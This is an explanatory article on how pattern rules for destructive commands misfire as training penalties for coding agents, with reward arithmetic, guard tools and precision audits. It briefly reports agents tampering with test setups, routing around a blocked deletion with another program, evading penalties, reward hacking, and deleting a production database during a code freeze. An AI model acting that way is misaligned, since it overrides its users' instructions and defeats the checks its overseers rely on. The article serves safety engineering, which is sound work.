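# False positives of destructive-command rules in the training of AI agents

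## How a rule about commands becomes a training penalty

A destructive-command rule is an automatic test for commands that can delete or overwrite data. Developers of AI agents use such rules to catch commands like `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, and `DROP TABLE`, which removes a table from a database. The simplest version, a pattern rule, compares the text of a command with a fixed pattern and flags the command if they match. Some flags are false positives, meaning that the user had authorised the command and it did no unwanted damage. For example, a rule might flag an authorised command that deletes a build folder, which the next compile will recreate.

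A false positive in a live product is usually a brief annoyance, but in training it can do more harm, because developers can subtract points from an AI system's score for every flag, and the system learns from that score. Agents have destroyed data that people needed, which gives developers a reason to add such a penalty. Researchers have published little about this exact penalty and more about similar rules, so some of its effects have to be worked out arithmetically.

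### Agents and the commands they run

A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, called a harness, executes part of that text as actions and returns the results to the model. Each action is a tool call, such as a database query or a file edit. Agents that write software very often use tool calls to run commands in a shell, the text interface programmers use to run programs and manage files. The agent reads each command's output and chooses the next command until it declares the task finished.

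Three of the commands below belong to Git, the program most software teams use to record versions of their code. Each recorded version is called a commit, and a branch is a named line of commits. The commands differ a good deal in what a user can recover after running them.

| Command | What it does | What the user can get back |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf` | Deletes a folder and everything below it. The `-r` extends the deletion to subfolders; the `-f` suppresses confirmation questions. | The shell has no wastebasket, so the user needs a backup or a disk snapshot. Files already committed to Git come back from the repository, unless the repository's own data went too. |
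| `git push --force` | Replaces a branch on the shared server with the local version, even if the server holds commits that the local version lacks. | The displaced commits usually survive for a while on the server, and in the copy of any colleague who had fetched them. Someone has to find them and push them again. |
| `git reset --hard` | Moves the current branch to a chosen commit and makes the tracked files match it. | Commits come back through the reflog, Git's local record of where branches pointed, typically for 30 days or more. Uncommitted edits are mostly gone. |
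| `git clean -fd` | Deletes untracked files and folders, meaning those that Git has never recorded. | Nothing from Git, which never had a copy. Only a backup helps. |
| `DROP TABLE` | Removes a database table, with its definition and all its rows. | A backup or the database's recovery log. PostgreSQL can undo the command inside an uncommitted transaction; MySQL commits it at once. |

The severity of the loss depends mostly on things other than the command name and its flags. `rm -rf build/` deletes files that take a few minutes to recompile, while `rm -rf ~/` deletes the user's home folder. Pattern rules also produce false negatives, which are harmful commands that they don't flag. A rule that looks for `rm` would miss `find ~/ -delete`, which empties the same home folder.

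### From a match to a lower reward

In reinforcement learning, a training program lets the model attempt a task, usually in a sandbox (an isolated environment where its actions can't reach real data), and scores the attempt with a number called the reward. One complete attempt, including all its tool calls, is called a rollout. The program then adjusts the model to make its behavior in high-scoring rollouts more likely. For coding tasks, the reward often depends only on whether the project's tests pass at the end, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

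Training adjusts the model according to each rollout's advantage, which measures how much better the rollout did than expected. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, the model attempts the same task several times, and the expected reward is the average across those attempts. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage, meaning a reward above the average, more likely and those below the average less likely.

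*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) bases its case for penalties on the fact that outcome rewards don't distinguish between successful rollouts. If every rollout in a group succeeds, all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, even if one rollout wiped a database on its way to passing the tests. Penalizing the destructive command gives that rollout a lower reward than the rollouts that avoided it.

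Now follow a single rule. Suppose the task is to repair a broken build, and the agent runs `rm -rf build/`, compiles again and passes the tests. The harness logs the command. A checking program compares the logged text with a pattern such as `rm\s+-rf` (the letters "rm", some white space, then "-rf"), finds a match and raises a flag. The trainer subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ for each flag, so the reward becomes

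$$R = O - \lambda n$$

where $O$ is the outcome reward and $n$ is the number of flags. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the successful rollout drops from 1 to 0.5. Nothing in this chain examines the folder.

The penalty's effect on what the model learns depends on the other attempts in the group. Suppose the model attempts the task four times. Two attempts pass the tests, one with the deletion and one without, and two fail. Without the rule, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, and both successes have an advantage of +0.5. With a penalty of 0.5, the rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0, and the average falls to 0.375. The success with the deletion now has an advantage of +0.125 and the other has +0.625, so training still reinforces the attempt with the deletion, but only a fifth as strongly as the other. A penalty of 1 would give it the same reward as the two failures.

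That arithmetic spreads the penalty over the whole rollout, including the good repair. Li and Shi instead apply the penalty to the tokens (fragments of text) that make up the offending command, and they scale it separately from the outcome reward. This makes the command less likely in that situation without reducing the credit for the rest of the rollout.

### Blocking, asking, discarding and penalising

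Subtracting points is only one thing a developer can do with a flag. The harness can also block the command, or pause and ask a person, or the developers can discard the whole rollout from their training data. These choices are easy to run together because the same pattern can serve all of them. But blocking and asking control what happens on the machine and leave the model as it was, while discarding and penalising change what the model learns. (Blocking can have an indirect effect if it stays on during training: an agent that needed the blocked command may fail the task and lose the outcome reward.)

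Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives a reason for blocking dangerous commands. He trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, with each task in its own container and no network access. According to the logs, the agent still attempted dangerous commands such as `chattr -i`. Verma says this command makes files immutable, but `chattr +i` locks a file and `-i` unlocks it. The correction somewhat strengthens his argument, since an agent would have to unlock a protected test setup before tampering with it. He concludes that cutting off the network isn't enough and that the sandbox also needs a command filter, partly to keep the environment working and partly to stop the agent from "winning" by sabotage. Such a filter controls which commands can run. The reward in his first run was only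 the test result, and the changes he tabulates for the five later runs include no penalty for dangerous commands.

A known weakness of asking a person for permission is that they may say yes without reading the request closely. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, cite Anthropic's finding that users accepted about 93% of manual permission prompts, though some of those approvals were surely correct.

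Developers often train a model to imitate recorded rollouts, and discarding keeps flagged rollouts out of that training data. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) describes a filter of this kind for a coding model from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. For its general tool-use data, a first layer of fixed checks, including "tool-blacklist detection", removes unsafe, invalid or hallucinated rollouts. A language model then grades the rest for correctness, efficiency and naturalness, and only rollouts that pass both layers go into training.

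The report doesn't print the blacklist. If the entries are tool names, the check can't separate `ls`, which lists files, from `rm -rf`, because a coding agent normally runs both through the same shell tool. If they are command patterns, false positives get expensive quickly. The team's rollouts average 15 tool calls, and the longest exceed 100. Suppose a pattern wrongly matched 1% of harmless calls, independently of one another. It would then throw away about 14% of harmless 15-call rollouts and 63% of harmless 100-call ones, along with every useful step they contained. (The 1% is an invented figure; the point is how fast the loss grows with length.)

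Discarding a rollout also provides no negative signal. The model trains on the remaining rollouts, which contain fewer examples of the flagged command, so it may keep its existing habits. A penalty directly trains the model not to use the command.

### Penalties in published recipes

The KwaiKAT Team use penalties too, in a later stage of training. The main part of the reward comes from test results, and the agent gets a full score only if it fixes the bug and breaks nothing that worked before. Behaviour rules also penalise repeated text, garbled characters, malformed tool calls, tool calls in the wrong part of the output, duplicate calls within a turn and too many calls in parallel, whether or not the task succeeded.

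None of these rules concerns destructive commands, and one encourages the agent to remove its temporary scripts, logs and cache files once the task is done. Adding a plain `rm -rf` pattern to this recipe would penalise cleanup that this rule rewards. The team are wary of hard-coded rules in general, and warn of "potentially unfair penalties for valid exploration". For behaviour that depends on context, they train a separate judge model and reduce its reward whenever it reports a violation that human annotators had not marked.

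Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, go down to the single step. Their training program gives each tool call a score of 0 or −1, never anything positive, so that the agent can't collect points by performing for the rules. There are six rules, all aimed at padding:

- running the same command three times in a row
- commands that do nothing, such as a bare delay
- shell commands that only print fixed text
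- scripts that only print fixed text
- steps with no action before the final one
- re-running a command within a stage when nothing has changed

Wang and colleagues also have no rule about destructive commands, but a rule about deletions could be used in the same way as theirs. They divide each rollout into stages, such as reproducing a bug or verifying a fix, and check whether each stage met its goal. In a successful rollout, a step in a completed stage earns 1.5, and a flag from a rule lowers that by 2.5, to −1. In a failed rollout, the same kind of step earns −0.8, and a flag lowers it to −1; a step in a stage that missed its goal already earns −1.2, and a flag doesn't change that. The step rules apply only to tasks where none of the attempts succeeded or at least 75% did. For other tasks, every step gets the outcome reward.

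So a flag carries almost no penalty on tasks the agent always fails and a large one on tasks it usually solves. A false positive from a deletion rule would therefore bring the largest penalties on tasks the agent already does well. This is a deduction from Wang and colleagues' formula, as they didn't test such a rule.

Tu and Tu combine blocking, asking and penalising in one system. A program they call a broker checks the type, options and paths of each proposed command before it runs, and afterwards compares the state of the files and of Git with what was there before. Each task has a limit on the authority it reasonably needs, and one penalty covers only what goes beyond that limit. The same command can therefore incur this penalty in one task but not in another, which a pattern rule can't achieve. Blocked commands also lower the reward, although they did no damage. Completing the task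 adds 0.60, correctly escalating to a person adds 0.10, and a blocked action subtracts 0.75 times its severity. If severity can reach 1, one blocked command can subtract more than completing the task adds.

Laboratories train against destructive actions (OpenAI reports doing so for its coding models), but no published recipe appears to penalise destructive commands by their text alone. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses text matching to penalise tool calls instead. When the user's request is malicious, the training program penalises any output that contains the tag marking a tool call. With that reward alone, the model could still try to call tools without writing the tag, and a penalty on the string `rm -rf` might be evaded in a similar way. When the request is harmless, the agent is supposed to call ordinary tools directly, without stopping to ask. Similarly,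 the instructions for writing scoring criteria in *RUBAS* (2026) are to turn off most safety criteria for benign tasks. In both recipes, whether the safety penalty applies depends on the nature of the request.

Li and Shi's penalty comes closest to the one discussed here. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks that agents solve with real shell commands in containers, their rule engine penalises destructive actions; their two examples are `rm -rf` and dropping a database. The engine considers the state of the environment before the action as well as the action itself, so it is not strictly a pattern rule. Over five training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model, violations fell from 3.71 per rollout under outcome-only training to 0.66 with the penalty, while the number of productive commands rose.

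That is direct evidence that penalising commands changes which ones an agent runs. But the model solved only about a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalty, so it is hard to tell whether the penalty interfered with work that required a deletion. Li and Shi call the flagged actions "genuinely destructive", but their main text doesn't say how many harmless commands were flagged, so some of the drop may be ordinary cleanup that the agent stopped doing.

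## Why the rules fire on routine cleanup

Whether a deletion does harm depends mostly on what the target is, who made it, whether anyone can rebuild it, and whether the user authorised its removal. The text of a command rarely contains any of this. For example, `rm -rf build/` gives the name of a folder but not its contents. *oops-guard* (2026) documents a small shell safety tool that pauses a risky command and reports how many files it would delete, which database it would change and whether the user has uncommitted work. The tool has to get this information from the machine because the command seldom includes it. The machine doesn't show whether the user authorised the deletion either, since that depends on what the user asked for.

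Most published pattern lists belong to tools that block or question commands in live use. A training program that applied the same patterns would flag the same commands, so these tools are good evidence of which harmless commands a penalty would hit, though not of how often. OrchestKit's *Dangerous Command Blocker* is typical. Its list, which users can't change, includes `git reset --hard`, `git clean -fd`, force pushes, `drop database` and `truncate table`. It catches the force-push flags anywhere in the command.

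### Folders that a build can recreate

Developers often run `rm -rf build/` before recompiling to clear stale files. JavaScript projects keep downloaded packages in `node_modules`, and a standard fix for package conflicts is to run `rm -rf node_modules` and reinstall. Recompiling or reinstalling usually takes only a few minutes.

*Block Dangerous Commands Hook (block-dangerous)* describes a hook, a script that the harness runs before each tool call, that denies `rm -rf ./node_modules ./dist`. Both folders normally hold generated files, but the page presents the command as an accidental attempt to delete everything. After the denial, the agent in the example suggests `npx rimraf node_modules`, which would still delete `node_modules` using a different program.

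Destructive Command Guard, or dcg, is a much more elaborate tool. In the documentation of *destructive_command_guard 0.5.6*, Emanuel and Gordon (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to delete the build artifacts, and the agent runs `rm -rf ./build`. By default, dcg blocks every `rm -rf` outside temporary directories, so the user has to add an exception for this clear false positive.

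Emanuel and Gordon reasonably worry that a typo or a badly expanded variable can turn cleanup into a disaster. A catalogue entry for their tool, *dcg*, describes an agent that means to clean up build artifacts but types `rm -rf ./src` and deletes the source code. Emanuel and Gordon accept a few unnecessary prompts to avoid losing work. That is probably worthwhile when a person can approve the command a moment later, but a mistaken penalty in training is not corrected this way.

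A list of safe folder names would remove many false positives, because a folder's name is a good clue to its contents, but it would also allow some harmful deletions. Some projects keep handwritten scripts in `build/`, and some developers patch packages directly inside `node_modules`. In a container without network access, like the ones Verma used, an agent that deletes its packages can't download them again.

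### Files the agent made itself

The command `mktemp -d` creates an empty directory with a random name and prints its path. A careful script works in that directory and deletes it at the end. *Marketplace dcg*, a page offering dcg's instructions as an add-on for the coding agent Claude Code, has an install command that does this. It stores the directory's path in the variable `T`, downloads a repository into the directory, copies one folder out and finishes with `rm -rf "$T"`. The operator `&&` joins the steps, so the deletion runs only if everything before it succeeded. The deleted files are copies downloaded seconds earlier, and the originals are still online.

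None of this is apparent from `rm -rf "$T"` on its own. If an earlier command had set `T` to the user's home folder, the same command would delete it. Emanuel and Gordon list safe patterns for `/tmp/*`, `/var/tmp/*` and several spellings of the standard variable `$TMPDIR`, but not for an arbitrary variable such as `$T`. Judging by that list, dcg would block the command that installs dcg's own instructions.

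A record of who created each file, known as its provenance, would be enough to distinguish routine cleanup from destructive deletion. The harness already has much of this information because it logs the agent's tool calls.

### Databases that exist for one test run

Many test suites start a new database in a container, create tables, fill them with invented rows and delete everything afterwards. A suite that reuses the container may begin with `DROP TABLE IF EXISTS users` to clear out leftover test data that nobody needs.

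*Soteria* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' plans against formal rules, and one of its database rules is a pure text test. For every query $q$, it requires

$$\neg\,\text{Contains}(q, k) \quad \text{for each } k \in \{\text{DROP TABLE},\ \text{DROP DATABASE},\ \text{TRUNCATE}\}$$

Under this rule, no query may contain any of the three phrases. Formal verification can prove that a plan obeys the rule, but not that the rule correctly identifies harmful queries. The rule forbids resetting the test database. Read literally, it also forbids an `INSERT` that saves the sentence "never run DROP TABLE by hand" in a table of notes. Another rule in the same set requires any query containing `DELETE` to also contain `WHERE`, but `DELETE FROM users WHERE true` satisfies that rule and removes every row.

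A drop can also be harmless because the agent undoes it. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, ran 22 kinds of scripted mistake against several databases, including a drop inside a transaction that the script then rolls back. A transaction groups statements so that the database can undo them together. PostgreSQL can undo a drop this way and MySQL can't, so `BEGIN; DROP TABLE users; ROLLBACK` is harmless in PostgreSQL but deletes the table in MySQL.

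Kaya and colleagues also gave live agents tasks in a simulated shop with a production area that holds the live data and a staging area that holds a copy for testing changes. In one task, the user says that the staging `audit_log` table is no longer in use and asks the agent to remove it entirely. The natural command is `DROP TABLE staging.audit_log`. A rule like *Soteria*'s would flag this command even though the user named the table and authorised its removal.

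### Force pushes after a rebase

Suppose an agent works on its own branch, `agent/fix-login`, while colleagues add commits to the main branch. Many teams want the agent to rebase its branch before merging, which means replaying its commits on top of the latest main. The replayed commits get new identifiers, so the local branch and the server's copy diverge, and the server rejects an ordinary push. The agent is then expected to run `git push --force origin agent/fix-login`. If nobody else has pushed to that branch, the command replaces only the old versions of the agent's own commits.

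Plain patterns can block safe commands along with destructive ones. AI Hero's example hook searches the raw command for each pattern on a list, including `git push`, so it blocks ordinary pushes as well as forced ones. A narrower pattern that looks for `--force` after `git push` still matches `--force-with-lease`, a safer option that refuses to overwrite commits the local repository has no record of. Emanuel and Gordon added a condition to their pattern so that dcg blocks `--force` but allows `--force-with-lease`.

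A more precise pattern does help here, because the two flags carry different risks. But neither flag shows whether a colleague also uses the branch, and a bare `git push --force` doesn't include the branch's name.

### Dangerous text that never runs

A rule that searches the whole command will also flag commands in which the dangerous phrase is only data. If a user asks for an audit of risky scripts, the agent might run `grep -rn "rm -rf" scripts/`, which searches a folder for the phrase. After replacing the risky lines, it might run `git commit -m "Replace rm -rf with a safer delete"`. Or it might be editing a Makefile, a file of build recipes, and add a recipe for deleting build output:

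```
cat <<'EOF' >> Makefile
clean:
	rm -rf build
EOF
```

Programmers call this construction a heredoc. The shell passes the lines between the two `EOF` markers to `cat` as text, and `cat` appends them to the Makefile. The command deletes nothing, but with the simple penalty, the agent would lose as much reward for running it as for deleting the user's home folder.

dcg tries to separate executed code from data before it applies its patterns. As Emanuel and Gordon describe it, the tool works in four passes:

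1. It finds quoted strings, comments and heredoc markers.
2. It works out how the command fits together, including pipes and commands nested inside other commands.
3. It looks for flags such as `-c` and `-e`, which tell many programs to run the string that follows.
4. It labels each stretch of text according to its role.

Command words and unquoted arguments count as executed, so dcg always checks them. It skips comments, and it can skip single-quoted strings because the shell doesn't expand anything inside them. It treats strings after `-c` as code and runs a further scan on heredoc bodies. If dcg can't determine whether text will be executed, it assumes that it will.

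Quotation marks alone don't show whether a command will run. `grep "git reset --hard" documentation.md` and `bash -c "git reset --hard"` contain the same quoted phrase, but `grep` searches for it and `bash` runs it. `psql -c "DROP TABLE users"` also sends its quoted string to PostgreSQL for execution. The classifier therefore has to account for what each program does with its arguments. If a program is unfamiliar, the classifier may flag harmless text or miss a destructive command.

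If a heredoc's opening marker is unquoted, the shell runs any `$(...)` expression in the body before passing the text on, so a document can contain a live command. *kenryu42/cc-safety-net v2.0.11*, the release notes of another guard, reports a fix for false blocks on such heredocs. The guard now treats the body as literal text if it has no dollar sign, backtick or backslash. Otherwise, it still scans the raw text, so a harmless document that mentions both `rm -rf` and `$HOME` could still trigger a block.

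Data can also become code later. When the agent writes the `rm -rf build` line into the Makefile, nothing is deleted until someone runs `make clean`. A plain pattern rule flags the edit but allows `make clean`, which deletes the folder. dcg has a separate mode for checking files before a commit, which treats Makefile recipe lines as executable.

Emanuel and Gordon claim "a significant reduction in false positives" from their classification but give no figure. In principle, better parsing can remove most of these errors, since the evidence is usually in the command itself. It can't prevent a false positive on an authorised `rm -rf build/`, which any parser will correctly label as executed.

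### Identical text, opposite verdicts

Suppose one agent runs `DROP TABLE users` in a container that a test suite started a minute ago, and another runs the same statement against a company's production database. A good rule would allow the test reset and flag the production drop.

A pattern rule can't do that. Its verdict is a function $f(s)$ of the command text $s$, while harm is a function $H(s, e)$ of the text and the situation $e$. If

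$$H(s, e_{\text{test}}) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad H(s, e_{\text{production}}) = 1,$$

then $f(s)$, which has one value, must be wrong in one of the two situations. A more elaborate pattern has the same problem, and so does a language model that receives only the command. Halving the penalty doesn't help either, because both agents would still lose the same amount.

A rule could sometimes identify the target from a command's text. For example, `psql -h prod-db -c "DROP TABLE users"` includes the server name. But an agent often connects through a stored setting such as `DATABASE_URL`, or types statements into a session it opened several tool calls earlier, and then the command doesn't include that name.

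Kaya and colleagues found a damaging example of this in Valkey, a data store whose databases have numbers instead of names. The command `FLUSHDB` empties whichever database the session is currently using. They put production data in database 0, where every connection starts. Of the 57 trials on Valkey's default settings that permanently lost protected data, 23 involved a `FLUSHDB` that the agent meant for staging. The same command would have reset staging correctly if the agent had switched databases first. The agents ran on small open models, and Kaya and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of database 0 affected the result, so the frequency is weak evidence about other systems, but `FLUSHDB` is ambiguous whichever model runs it and wherever the production data is.

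In *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, Jing (2026) describes tests for a gate, a program that decides whether a command may run. A separate component first works out the command's operation and the actual locations of its targets, and the gate decides from those. The tests require the gate to give the same decision to commands that are written differently but have the same effect, and different decisions to commands that are written identically but have different effects. A pattern rule cannot meet the second requirement because it looks only at how the command is written.

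The contents of the disk matter even when the path is fully spelled out, because the shell replaces a wildcard such as `*` with whatever matching files exist at that moment. In Jing's evaluation, deleting one decoy file from the test directory raised the share of planted bugs that the tests caught from 92% to 94%, because a wildcard then matched different files. Jing's gate can't carry information from one statement to the next, and it doesn't cover effects outside the filesystem, such as a dropped database table.

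Published guards treat the same command differently. dcg's safe list allows `rm -rf /tmp/*` because temporary directories are considered disposable. *SCOUT* (2026), on the safety of agents that operate computers, lists an overly broad `rm` over `/tmp/*` as an example of an unsafe action. Either treatment can be right, depending on the machine. In a container that only the agent uses, `/tmp` holds the agent's own leftovers, but on a shared server it may hold files that other people's programs are using.

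dcg also reverses its own verdict in one situation. It normally blocks `git checkout -- .`, which discards uncommitted edits to tracked files. According to Emanuel and Gordon, agents routinely got stuck when a rebase failed, because the usual way out was this command and they had to ask a person to run it. The tool now checks whether Git's folder for a rebase in progress exists, and allows the command if it does. The developers fixed a recurring false positive by examining the repository, since the text was the same in both cases.

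A program can look up paths, connections and the state of a repository, but it is harder to determine whether a user authorised a command. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that receives the command and some information about the filesystem, but neither the user's request nor the conversation. The guard takes account of where a command acts and whether it reads or writes there. This prevents a common false positive on `cat /etc/os-release`, which reads from a sensitive folder but only prints the operating system's name. But if one user asks for a folder's removal and another doesn't, the guard cannot distinguish the two deletions.

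Permission can also change while everything on the machine stays the same. Kaya and colleagues recount a case from July 2025, when the founder of SaaStr reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his production database during a declared code freeze. The platform's rollback restored the data. The freeze was an instruction, so a command that was acceptable the day before could be forbidden during it, even though the command itself was identical.

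Requests are often vague as well. The annotator guidelines for *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for harm that coding agents do while completing their tasks, give the example "prepare the directory for a clean run". The guidelines class this as a realistic, benign request, even though an agent could interpret it too broadly. They contrast it with an explicit request to delete every file, including those the script didn't create. An agent might run `rm -rf output/*` after either request. If the folder contains the user's own files, the command goes beyond the vague request but not the explicit one.

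Even with the whole conversation available, people can disagree about what the user authorised. In another of Kaya and colleagues' tasks, the user lists the tables that the production application needs and asks the agent to remove anything else. The list omits a backup copy of the orders table. Read literally, the request authorises its removal, but many owners would want it back. In 215 of the study's 392 trials with permanent losses, the agent deleted only this copy, and some of those trials came from a different task about freeing disk space. When Kaya and colleagues counted only original rows, the loss rate on MySQL's default settings fell from 15% to 7%. A rule's false positive count would similarly depend on how annotators read the request.

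### Eleven commands and what their harm depends on

The plain rule in this table ignores case and searches the whole command for `rm -rf`, `git reset --hard`, `drop table`, or `git push` followed by `--force`. It resembles OrchestKit's list but uses a broader pattern for `rm` and adds `drop table` from *Soteria*.

| Command | What decides whether it does harm | Plain rule |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf build/` | Whether a compile recreates everything in the folder | Flags |
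| `rm -rf node_modules` | Whether the packages are still available to download, and whether anyone edited them by hand | Flags |
| `rm -rf "$T"` | Whether `T` holds the path of a directory that the agent created | Flags |
| `rm -rf /tmp/*` | Whether other people or programs keep files there | Flags |
| `DROP TABLE users` | Which database the session uses, and whether the user wants the table gone | Flags |
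| `git push --force origin agent/fix-login` | Whether anyone else has pushed to the branch | Flags |
| `git reset --hard` | Whether the folder contains uncommitted edits that someone needs | Flags |
| `grep -rn "rm -rf" scripts/` | Nothing to decide: the phrase is a search term | Flags |
| `git commit -m "Explain the DROP TABLE policy"` | Nothing to decide: the phrase is part of a message | Flags |
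| `make clean` | What the Makefile's `clean` recipe deletes | Passes |
| `FLUSHDB` | Which database the session last selected | Passes |

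## How many flagged commands are harmless

Nine of the eleven commands in that table trigger the plain rule, but the commands are hand-picked and are poor evidence of what an agent usually runs. A developer who wants to penalise an agent for flagged commands needs to know what share of the flags will be mistakes. That share depends as much on how often the agent does anything harmful as on the rule.

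### Why a low false-positive rate can mislead

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless commands that a rule flags. Precision is the share of flagged commands that are harmful. When harmless commands vastly outnumber harmful ones, most of the commands a rule flags can be harmless even if its false-positive rate is very low.

Let $b$ be the base rate (the share of all commands that are harmful), $s$ the share of harmful commands that the rule catches, and $f$ the false-positive rate. Harmful flagged commands then make up $b \cdot s$ of all commands, and harmless flagged ones make up $(1-b) \cdot f$, so

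$$\text{precision} = \frac{b \cdot s}{b \cdot s + (1-b) \cdot f}$$

Suppose an agent runs 100,000 commands during training, 100 of them harmful. A destructive-command rule flags 95 of the harmful commands and 2% of the other 99,900, which is 1,998 harmless commands. Of the 2,093 flagged commands, 95 are harmful, a precision of about 4.5%. If every flag carries a penalty, about 21 of every 22 penalties are for harmless commands.

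Catching all 100 harmful commands would raise precision to only 4.8%. Reducing false positives helps far more. If $f$ falls to 0.1%, the rule flags about 100 harmless commands and precision rises to about 49%. To reach 90% precision, the rule could flag no more than 10 of the 99,900 harmless commands.

A false-positive rate of 2% also sounds better than it is, because agents spend much of their time listing files, reading code and running tests, which no deletion rule would flag. Suppose that routine `rm -rf` commands make up 2% of an agent's harmless commands. A rule that flags all of them and no other harmless commands has a false-positive rate of 2% over all harmless commands, but 100% over those deletions.

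### The same guard at three base rates

Nobody seems to know the real base rate of dangerous commands for coding agents, and Liu and colleagues say that public collections of commands can't supply it. Their main test set has 220 dangerous commands and 329 safe ones, a far higher share of dangerous commands than in any ordinary coding job. On that set, CARE, their shell guard discussed earlier, caught 75.91% of the dangerous commands and flagged 0.91% of the safe ones. The table applies those two rates to 10,000 commands at different base rates. Liu and colleagues give the counts in the middle row, and the other rows are calculated from the same two rates.

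| Harmful commands per 10,000 | Caught | Harmless but flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,007 (the test set's mix) | 3,042 | 55 | 98% |
| 100 | 76 | 90 | 46% |
| 10 | 8 | 91 | 8% |

The guard's false-positive rate also depends on which safe commands it is tested on. For a second round of tests, Liu and colleagues drew safe commands from a pool of 547, of which 170 looked dangerous but were harmless in context, such as deleting `.tmp` files from `/tmp`. The rate rose from 0.91% to between 8% and 13%. An agent that often cleans up after itself probably runs commands more like those in the second pool than the first.

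A plain pattern guard with 22 rules caught only 17% of the dangerous commands in the main test set. It flagged none of the 329 safe ones, so its precision on that set was 100%, but 329 commands are too few to establish that its false positive rate is zero. The 95% confidence interval for that rate, a range that contains the true value in about 95% of samples, runs from 0 to about 1.15%. If the rate were 1.15% and one command in a thousand were dangerous, precision would be about 1.5%.

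A rule can have few false positives because it seldom flags anything. *SkillGate* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious instruction files for coding agents, reports that one scanner flagged 0.73% of 1,500 harmless files and attributes this low rate to "a detector that rarely fires". Two other scanners, which rely on fixed checks, flagged 50.4% and 17.4% of the same files.

### Measurements close to deletion, force-push and SQL rules

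No published audit appears to report the precision of a deletion, force-push or SQL rule on real agent logs. The closest measurements use invented tool calls or concern other problems.

*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 23 rules at once, including rules on permanent deletion, force pushes and destructive SQL. The judges were decision models, which return a probability for each rule instead of writing text. With one-sentence rule definitions, the model Jev 1.14 had a false-positive rate of 2.49% per rule. Because each call was checked against all 23 rules, at least one rule fired on 77 of the 252 harmless tool calls (30.6%). When the definitions also included examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover, the per-rule rate fell to 0.83% and the share of harmless calls flagged fell to 4.8%.

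For a penalty, the rate per tool call matters more than the rate per rule, since one wrong match is enough to lower the reward. Even at the improved rate of 4.8%, only about 2% of flagged calls would be hazardous if one call in a thousand were hazardous overall. Beno's labels record whether a call has a hazardous property, such as permanently deleting data, and the main results don't take the user's request into account. An authorised deletion could therefore count as a correct match in his figures, although penalising it would be a mistake.

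A little evidence comes from code that agents actually wrote. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), automatic checkers examined 168 finished code changes by coding agents and raised 31 findings, all of which were false positives on a blind reading. Eight came from a check for unsafe SQL, which had flagged queries that inserted a fixed column list or sort order into their text but passed every value safely as a parameter. The checkers looked for bugs in code rather than commands like `DROP TABLE`, but the same arithmetic applies. The agents' code contained no real bugs of the kinds the checkers looked for, so the base rate was zero and every finding had to be false.

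### FrogNano: 546 flagged, 31 confirmed

The clearest published audit of broad rules on an agent's rollouts concerns cheating. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, describe a 4-billion-parameter coding model from Microsoft Research and check whether it engaged in reward hacking, meaning that it raised its score without solving the problem. Their first stage is a set of deliberately broad text rules. These search the agent's shell commands, code changes and claims of success for anything suspicious, such as a command that reads old versions of the code or an edit to a test file. In the second stage, a language model reads the evidence and decides. (Claude Code's classifier for shell commands also works in two stages.)

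The rules selected 546 of 2,499 rollouts, and the second stage confirmed 31 of those as attempted hacks, a precision of 5.7% (95% interval about 4% to 8%). The main text of the report gives different shares, with 21.3% of rollouts flagged and 2.5% confirmed. If both are shares of all rollouts, precision would be about 12%, which is still poor.

The false positives came from ordinary programming. Agents used Git to find when a bug first appeared, downloaded data that the bug report linked to, and added tests for the bugs they had fixed. Printing a commit's contents with `git show`, for example, is normal debugging if the commit is older than the agent's starting point, but it may be cheating if the commit is newer and contains the fix. The reviewer often can't tell which from the command alone and has to look up the commit's date.

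Kim and colleagues used the flags only to choose rollouts for review, where low precision means some extra reading. A trainer who had subtracted points for each flagged rollout would have penalised 515 rollouts wrongly and 31 correctly. This is an analogy for deletion rules and can't predict their precision, because reward hacking has its own base rate and its own range of harmless behaviour that resembles it. But it shows how badly text rules designed to miss as little as possible can perform on real agent behaviour.

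### Splunk's rule for deleting critical directories

Splunk, which makes software for searching security logs, publishes rules for detecting attacks. Its rule *Linux Deleting Critical Directory Using RM Command* raises an alert when `rm` runs with `-rf` on a path that contains `/boot/`, `/var/log/`, `/etc/` or `/dev/`. The rule checks which program ran, so using `grep` to search for the text `rm -rf` doesn't trigger it. It is much narrower than a pattern that matches every `rm -rf`.

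Splunk lists automation by administrators and network operators as a known source of false positives. It tells users to remove these results with a filter that is empty by default, so each company has to work out its own exceptions. An agent that maintains servers does much the same work as those administrators and would presumably trigger the same alerts.

The list of paths also causes both false positives and missed detections. Read literally, the pattern matches `rm -rf build/etc/cache`, which only deletes a folder inside a project, but misses `rm -rf /etc`, because that command has no slash after `etc`.

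A second rule, Splunk's *Linux Data Destruction Command*, flags `rm` with `--no-preserve-root`, which turns off the program's protection against deleting the whole filesystem. Splunk says it has identified no false positives for this rule. That is plausible, since routine cleanup almost never needs the option. But the rule would miss nearly every harmful deletion by an agent, including `rm -rf ~/`. Neither page gives a measured rate.

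### How to audit a rule

A developer can measure precision by checking a sample of flags by hand. The sample should come from the logs of the agent in training, because results on invented examples may not carry over. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) compares three scanners that search code for leaked passwords and keys. The scanner with the worst precision on constructed examples raised the fewest findings per line on about 290,000 lines of real code, although all ten of those findings were false.

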